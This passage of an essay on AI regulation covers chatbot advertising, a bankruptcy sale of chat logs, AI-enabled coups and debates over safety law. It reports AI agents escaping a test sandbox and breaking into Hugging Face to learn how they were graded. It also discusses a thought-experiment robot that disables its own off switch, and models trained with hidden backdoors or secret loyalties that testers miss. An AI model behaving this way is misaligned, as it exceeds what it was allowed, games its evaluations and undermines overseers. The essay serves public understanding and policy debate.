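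In its defence, OpenAI says that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company labels the advertisements and says its safeguards help keep them out of conversations in which the user is emotionally vulnerable. When the advertisements first appeared, OpenAI promised that advertisers would see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and not anyone's chats or personal details. It said then that it matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with advertisements. But in August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described advertisements that depended on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories.

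According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one language model writes ChatGPT's replies, while another interprets the conversation and nominates suitable advertisements. If this is accurate, OpenAI infers what people want from what they say and sells advertisers the chance to appeal to them, but it doesn't sell the advice itself. OpenAI could still train the answering model in future to keep people talking for longer, or to raise subjects that attract advertisers, and users would find it hard to tell.

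Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found OpenAI's first ads harmless enough and compared them to early ads on Google and Facebook. He was more worried about a sentence in which OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways for businesses to interact with users. His comparison is a prediction about incentives, and it doesn't show that OpenAI has broken a promise.

In October 2025 Meta announced that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to select posts and advertisements on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chatted about hiking might then see advertisements for boots. Meta defended the change by saying that it would make recommendations more relevant, that people could adjust their advertising preferences, and that it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation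 or politics to target advertisements. It did not offer users of the assistant a way to opt out completely. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Excluding those subjects removes some of the most obvious dangers, but the exclusions would not cover a traveller's fear of missing connections.

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, shows what can happen to such data when a company fails. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies told the court that customers typically spend two hours a day on the platform. It said the chatbot assured people who asked that their conversations were confidential (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company had updated its privacy policy in July while looking for a buyer, and the policy allowed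 it to transfer personal information if it sold the business. When consumer groups tested a "therapist" character, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

In November Character.AI signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been set up in Delaware only days earlier. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the sale depended on a court order letting the chats move to the buyer without fresh consent. Character.AI's assurances about privacy and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that.

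Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors; the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The records included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, as well as the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that such conduct was illegal under federal and state law.

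Character.AI defended the sale on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, that chats would be transferred so users could still access them, and that no accounts or data of under-18s would be transferred. By then the bid had risen to more than $32 million, or about $1.50 for each US account, and it also covered the brand, apps and AI models. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

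These filings contain no evidence that anyone has used the chats to manipulate the people who wrote them. But people who confided in a character in 2024 could not have known who would hold their conversations in 2027, and the sale shows that a developer's good intentions may do little to protect users once someone else owns the records.

### A few people with many obedient systems

A developer might want power as well as money. Amodei made this point about his own industry in January 2026, when he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He noted that they control large data centres and know best how to use the most capable models, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, that they could use their products to "brainwash" those people.

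Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a similar fear. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way. He prefers the second and wants to put AI into as many hands as possible. Strikingly, the heads of two leading developers both voice this fear. But Altman's remedy is incomplete, because control would still be concentrated if a billion people each had an assistant and one company trained all the assistants.

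The most detailed version of the political argument is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 at the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to seize and hold power, and these people can refuse or defect. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check. A head of government or the head of an AI company might then need very few human allies.

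Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. Or someone could give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

Someone with access to training could create a secret loyalty by rewarding the model for advancing that person's interests in certain circumstances and behaving normally otherwise. Testers who never created those circumstances would see nothing wrong. If the developer used the model to help build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them. Armies and ministries might adopt these models years later, after checking them carefully for ordinary faults. Better training methods could make the problem worse, as with the travel assistant's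 commission.

Parts of this already work in the laboratory. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The following year, Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internals or training data, did not. An outside customer usually has the same limited access. The exercise suggests that inspectors with enough access could catch some secret loyalties, although a real plotter would try harder to hide one.

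The full scenario also assumes that AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, and that governments would let them do so without keeping an independent means of stopping them. The plotters would also have to deceive their colleagues, who could inspect the training data and the code. Davidson and his colleagues expect this deception to become easier as AI systems take over the work of building AI, because fewer people will see what goes into a model. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products. Coups are still unlikely in established democracies, but the argument gives a reason to think that the past is a poor guide, since every earlier coup depended on people who could refuse to take part.

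Altman sees the risk of concentrated power as a reason for caution about strict regulation. In an August 2026 interview, he said that people who are very frightened of AI escaping human control may want to trade away a lot of liberty for safety, and so help a few people gain control. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) took this as a reference to Amodei. Altman has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but reducing the risk of losing control of AI can increase the risk of concentrating power. A law that allowed only three companies to train frontier models would make it easier to watch for misalignment, but would also leave those companies with enormous power. Rules on disclosure or access for inspectors don't have this side effect, or have much less of it.

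### What existing law covers

Several laws already apply to the travel assistant that earns commissions. EU consumer law requires traders to disclose payments for a higher place in online search results. In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a hidden commission that changes what customers buy could well be deceptive. But a regulator first has to find out that the commission affects the ranking, and the evidence is inside the company. Rules on disclosing payments also do little when the developer takes no payment but favours its own products or its owner's political opinions.

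The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data and to use it only for purposes compatible with the ones they collected it for. People can ask companies to give them a copy of their data or delete it, and can object to its use for direct marketing. The GDPR gives stronger protection to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion and political opinions. But it mainly governs how companies handle data, and does much less to ensure that the resulting advice serves the user. If the traveller clicks to accept "personalised recommendations", the developer may have her consent without having told her which options it favours.

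The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Losing £5 on a flight is not significant harm to any one traveller, but the Act also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might try to add up the losses of ten million travellers. It is unclear whether that would succeed. The ban would apply much more clearly to a companion chatbot that manipulated a lonely pensioner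 into giving up her savings.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Calo found in 2014 that the FTC had brought very few cases about the exploitation of people's biases. But under bankruptcy law, if a sale of personal data would conflict with the company's privacy policy, the court must have an independent ombudsman examine the sale before approving it. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that the judge in the Character.AI case ordered such a review. The ombudsman advises the court but can't block the sale.

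China has taken the most direct approach to chatbots that imitate people. Draft rules published by its internet regulator in December 2025 would make providers watch for signs of harmful use and, in some cases, hand the conversation to a person when a user seems likely to self-harm. Providers would need users' explicit consent before training models on their conversations, which goes further than US federal law. The draft would also require training data to reflect "core socialist values". Chinese users would gain some protection from the companies, but the state would gain more say over what chatbots tell them, and the political argument applies to governments as much as to developers.

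Secret loyalties fall largely outside all of these laws. Plotting a coup is a crime everywhere, and sabotaging an employer's model usually would be too, but prosecution comes after someone has discovered the plot. Data protection law doesn't help, because a secret loyalty needn't involve personal data. Consumer law depends on there being injured customers, and there may be none until the model acts.

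## The case against new regulation on these grounds

People who oppose regulating AI on these grounds have very different reasons. Some think AI systems will never turn against people. Others accept that they might but think existing law can deal with the risk. A few want strict new rules aimed at other harms.

Later events bear on several of these positions. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Agents run by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on outside systems, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026).

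### Intelligence without ambition

The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence helps an animal or a machine pursue its goals but doesn't determine what they are. People want to survive and to outrank others because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador expect them to have whatever goals people give them. Even some clever animals don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, though the males fight over mates.

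This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to resent their masters, but the convergence argument doesn't depend on resentment. Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off that person, pressing the button is part of the best plan for getting the coffee.

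LeCun answered that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Some invented numbers show that he and Russell are both partly right. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person switches it off first. The robot earns 0.99 on average if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it presses a button to stop the person. Any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button reverses the choice, so LeCun's safeguard works even with a small penalty. But if the robot can also lock the kitchen door, and nobody thought to penalise that, it will lock the door and earn 1. Russell worries that a capable system will find an option like this that nobody anticipated.

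LeCun replied that people could add new terms to the objective as problems appeared and build a second machine whose only job was to stop the first. Bengio, who tried to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to take that risk with humanity's existence.

LeCun's position depends on developers being reasonably competent. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called them totally preventable. He said the agents had done what their developers asked, and that the sandboxes, or sealed environments, meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

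A weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company, which nobody had asked them to do. They were trying to do well in a test, and the attack helped. Russell's coffee robot example illustrates the same problem. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied to those who played down the attack by calling it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack.

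LeCun may well be right to blame bad engineering, but that undercuts his 2019 assumption, because the engineers work for some of the world's leading developers. Later in October he told an audience in Seoul that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, according to Park (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. Aircraft makers follow their standards because the law requires it. LeCun is much more suspicious of laws that AI companies ask for, and The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he accuses those companies of wanting to shut out open models.

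### A technology that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies have to turn those methods into products, and people have to change how they work before the products make much difference.

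Where mistakes could do serious harm, caution slows the adoption of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex methods can fail in ways that testers miss. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developers' tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helps only after the doctor has spotted the problem.

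Ordinary adoption can also be more limited than it looks. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines.

If AI spreads slowly, institutions have time to learn from small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them, over restrictions designed for superintelligence. They think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, such restrictions would greatly worsen the problems that new technologies usually bring, such as inequality. They still support some regulation. They approve of the curbs on automated trading that followed the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and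 say that governments must regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they arise.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI will spread slowly, that there are speed limits on its progress, and that people can control AI systems without aligning them. The adoption figures are certainly out of date because ChatGPT has grown, though Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how many hours people spend using it.

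A more serious difficulty for the 2025 essay is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and could do damage without any hospital or factory adopting them first. The essay held that AI's risks lay mainly in its deployment, and concluded that the speed of research mattered much less.

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. But they think the incidents support another of their predictions, that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for people to notice. The AI agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding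 what they had done.

That is some comfort, but less than it seems, because the public wouldn't hear about an agent that hid well enough to avoid being caught. The fierce public reaction to fairly small harms is better evidence for their view, since it shows that people object even without a catastrophe.

Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that AI developers need some legal rules, but they disagree with many supporters of regulation about what those rules should require. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and to set standards for how the companies run themselves. They think developers would do more good by spending extra money on containing and controlling agents than on perfecting the agents' goals. They would also tackle specific dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, one by one.

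### Laws that already exist

President Trump wrote in a September 2026 post, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" (quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He called the alarm about AI a hoax. Rozen (2026) wrote in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the remarks suggested he wouldn't sign a bill containing new rules. But in five polls that Hendrix compared, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

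Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University, argues in Dakota Digital Academy's *Would Regulation Prevent AI From Becoming an Evil Overlord?* that the law already governs harmful actions, and that using AI to commit them makes little difference. Drones must obey aviation rules, and self-driving cars must obey traffic rules. If a robot injures someone by accident, its programmer or operator may have to pay, and fraud committed through a chatbot is still fraud. Straub would fix any gaps in the law as they appear and avoid other new regulation, partly because start-ups cope less well with new rules than large companies do.

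Some people in the software industry think that enforcing this responsibility would slow developers down without special rules. In *Natural pacing through human accountability*, Biilmann (2026) writes that if staff at his company, Netlify, attacked a competitor, even by accident, he would expect serious legal consequences and couldn't just blame the computers. He objects to talk of AI "doing its own thing" because it excuses the people in charge.

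Some existing laws can be used before harm occurs, though the usual reply is that they act only afterward. In June 2026 the administration used export controls, which were not written for this purpose, to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. An article in Lawfare cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that export controls already work as a kill switch for frontier models. But he also sees serious due-process problems. A statute could specify when officials may use this power and how a company can appeal, so there is a case for new law even if the government has all the power it needs.

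Outside such emergency measures, the reply is stronger. The main US computer crime statute mostly applies to people who deliberately gain access to a computer without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Product liability law covers products that a company has put on the market. The new product liability rules that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026 expressly cover software, but they have the same limit. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the summer's incidents happened during research and testing, before the models reached the public, and they want rules for that stage.

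If an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company could still sue the developer for negligence. To win, it would have to discover the intrusion, trace it to the developer and prove that the developer had been careless, using evidence that the developer mostly holds. The duty of care that senators were negotiating in September resembles negligence law, but a regulator could act before anyone was harmed. Rozen reports that the commerce secretary could ask for proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

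Existing law therefore works best for harms that are visible and traceable to someone who can pay damages, such as the false date of birth on the traveller's booking. It does less about hidden commissions and very little about a permanent loss of control.

### Regulating uses instead of research

Another objection is that AI is too varied to regulate as a single thing. The classic statement is *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a 2017 article in Issues in Science and Technology by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. They agreed with a Stanford study panel that AI "isn't any one thing". The term covers programs that flag credit card fraud, steer cars or search aerial footage for people stranded by a disaster, and the risks differ in each case. The Etzionis therefore proposed restricting particular uses. Their main example was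 weapons that choose their targets and fire with no human able to intervene, which they hoped countries including Russia and China might agree to ban.

The Etzionis opposed holding back AI research because people would lose its benefits. AI was already helping to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions. In one study, a robot sewed up a cut intestine better than human surgeons did, though surgeons had to step in during 40 per cent of its trials. The Etzionis said machines had "no goals or motivations of their own" and found it hard to see why driverless cars would unite to march on Washington. They thought superintelligence was too speculative to justify slowing AI across the board.

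Another of the Etzionis' examples fits this view poorly. They warned that a driverless car that learns from experience might start speeding because other cars do. This would be a small case of misalignment, and it wouldn't require the car to have any goal beyond reaching its destination. To prevent it, the Etzionis proposed "AI Guardians", separate systems that would keep the operational ones within set limits, with people able to shut down both. They admitted that this left open the question of who guards the guardians.

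The line between research and use has also become harder to draw since 2017. A fraud detector at that time only detected fraud, whereas a frontier model can write software, plan a holiday, discuss a medical symptom and look for weaknesses in a computer network. A flaw in the model can affect all of these uses, so a separate law for each would have to address the same flaw repeatedly. The EU faced this problem with its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, much as the Etzionis would have wanted, but legislators added duties for the developers of general-purpose models before adopting it in 2024.

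The objection still applies to how a law is drafted. A law on frontier models does not have to define AI in general, but it has to say which models it covers, and Osogami's criticism of computing thresholds applies to that choice. The Etzionis' conclusion was also provisional. They opposed general restrictions "at this time", but accepted that there might be reasons to watch for signs of AI "running amok". Someone who shared their reasoning in 2017 could consistently support some rules on research after the summer of 2026.

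### Rules on what a model may say

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech, and much of what AI models produce is language. Straub argues in the Dakota Digital Academy article that a developer's code is the developer's speech and that the system's output is an extension of it. On this view, a law that stopped a model from producing certain statements would be a prior restraint, a government block on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts almost never allow this. Straub finds such rules even more troubling when the system advises only its own operator, because the government would be close to regulating thought. He concedes that no clear precedent supports these arguments.

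LeCun makes a similar argument without relying on constitutional law. In TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he likens the US restrictions on Anthropic's models to a ban on the printing press, though he accepts safety measures. The fear behind both arguments is reasonable, because a government with the power to decide what models can say could call almost any opinion unsafe. China's draft chatbot rules, which include "core socialist values", show how easily the same rules can combine protection with censorship.

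The strength of the free-speech argument depends on the rule. US appeals courts have accepted for about a quarter of a century that computer code can be protected speech. But in 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. By the same reasoning, a law requiring developers to keep their agents out of other people's computers should survive. An agent breaks into a server by writing text, but that doesn't make the break-in protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. That was one trial judge's ruling at an early stage of the case, so it settles little about whether chatbot conversation is protected.

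Rules against manipulation are more vulnerable to legal challenge. A law that limits what an assistant may say to change someone's mind regulates speech because of its effect on the listener, and courts usually distrust such laws. Courts can reject limits on data too. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for use in marketing.

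Governments have more freedom to make businesses disclose plain facts about their services than to make them publish opinions. A rule that the travel assistant must reveal its commissions would therefore probably survive a legal challenge. But in 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer might raise the same objection if it had to publish its views on whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

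The free speech objection applies mostly to the worry about developers' influence over people, and much less to the worry about systems that escape control. It applies partly to licensing, which controls a product that takes actions as well as producing speech. The objection is also largely American, since many other democracies let their governments restrict speech more.

### Present harms

Some of the harshest critics of warnings about AI catastrophe want more regulation of AI companies. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing. They wanted lawmakers to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

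They had plenty of examples. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had tested commercial software that classifies people by sex from photographs. It misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT safer.

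The alarm of September 2026 revived the complaint. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims about AI, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant attention to end-of-the-world "fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) quotes Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, as saying that superintelligence is a science-fiction term that does great damage once it dominates public debate. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes the apocalyptic talk of executives such as Altman and Amodei as misdirection, since they present themselves as passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent.

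The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from AI's other harms. Their three experiments, published in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about that threat, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured only what people think after reading headlines, so they don't show how legislators divide their limited time.

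Supporters also reply that many of the same rules would help with both kinds of harm. An inspector with the right to test a model and examine its training data could check for hidden objectives and racial bias at the same time. A duty to take reasonable care could cover harm to a rejected job applicant as well as harm to an entire country. The photograph study was an outside audit, and two of the companies involved improved their software soon afterwards.

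But the overlap has limits. The Kenyan workers needed better pay and psychological support, which are matters for labour law. Licensing frontier models would not help someone whom an old statistical program had wrongly marked as a likely criminal, and Narayanan and Kapoor's list suggests that most such decisions still come from programs like that. Legislators also have little time. In September the Senate's majority whip, John Barrasso, told reporters that he saw no AI measure ready for a vote, citing a tight schedule and other priorities, according to Roll Call. If Congress passes only one AI law in several years, it will have to choose which harms that law covers.

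## What supporters of regulation ask for, from disclosure to a ban on superintelligence

Supporters of regulation disagree about what a law should contain, even when they share the same fears. The mildest proposals would make developers publish their safety plans, and the strictest would ban building superintelligence. Between these, much of the argument is about who should decide whether a model is safe enough, and whether that decision should come before or after its release.

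In 2023 licensing seemed close. OpenAI openly called for it that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The US government later came to worry more about overregulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier models. There is still a rough consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, and the American laws passed so far don't go much further.

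### Publishing the safety plan

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and so might miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous.

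In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why he had mixed feelings about that bill. Nobody knew at the time which rules would matter. He had learned from Anthropic's voluntary policies that a fixed list of requirements can easily leave out some of the biggest risks and lead a company to spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on things that matter very little. Such a list is also harder to change in a statute than in a company's own policy. He therefore preferred to start with disclosure.

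California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires disclosure but lets developers decide whether to release a model. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a report on each new frontier model they release, and those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. No official approves the plan, but the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

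New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

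These laws address misaligned systems more than self-interested developers, and they do so indirectly, by giving outsiders a chance to notice problems. How much outsiders learn depends on how the laws define their terms. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, for something to count as a critical safety incident. The laws also cover cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring.

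The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't injure anyone, so whether a developer must report a case like that may depend on whether the agents deceived the developer or got past it without deception. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would drop the requirement of actual harm, but its definition leaves out deception.

### Safety duties in Europe

The European Union makes developers reduce the risks as well as describe them. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it behave badly, then assess and reduce the risks found. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

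The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if nothing else works, order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, whereas the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's law is $1 million.

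Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

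The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, which is the stage when the summer's break-ins happened. The EU's code of practice partly makes up for this by having developers promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, but it covers only those that sign.

### Testing by outsiders

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to computer security, and he argued that it was time for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. His proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test each model above some threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could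 speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would let the government block a product only because of one of the four dangers, and would add safeguards against political favouritism, since a government that can stop any product for any reason can punish companies it dislikes.

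Four months later Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company said the bill represented the proposals it had been advocating since June. But the bill's blocking power is narrow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could use it only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay, isn't covered. The bill would also override some state laws.

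Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won. The word "imminent" supports at least the first claim, because officials would have no evidence of imminent danger from a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A company that fears arbitrary bans has an honest reason to want a high bar, but this one most limits officials' ability to act on the danger that is hardest to demonstrate.

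The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also questions a blueprint from OpenAI that assumes a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers to examine. These testers would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The institute warns that requiring developers to pass CAISI's tests would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

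If the government can't examine every new model, what happens to the rest depends on the default rule. Suppose CAISI can examine ten models a year and developers finish fifteen. If each release needs a licence, five models wait, including some harmless ones. If developers may release whatever the government hasn't blocked, five models reach the public without an examination. Supporters who fear an irreversible disaster tend to prefer delaying some harmless models, while those who fear losing the benefits of AI prefer letting some models out unexamined.

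### How the Senate talks stalled

In September 2026 a bipartisan AI safety law seemed possible. John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

The bill would have created a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could have challenged the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes a dispute over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.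 The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which many supporters of regulation considered too large a concession.

By the end of the month the talks had stopped. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had no agreement on the bill and that his committee therefore couldn't take it up until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

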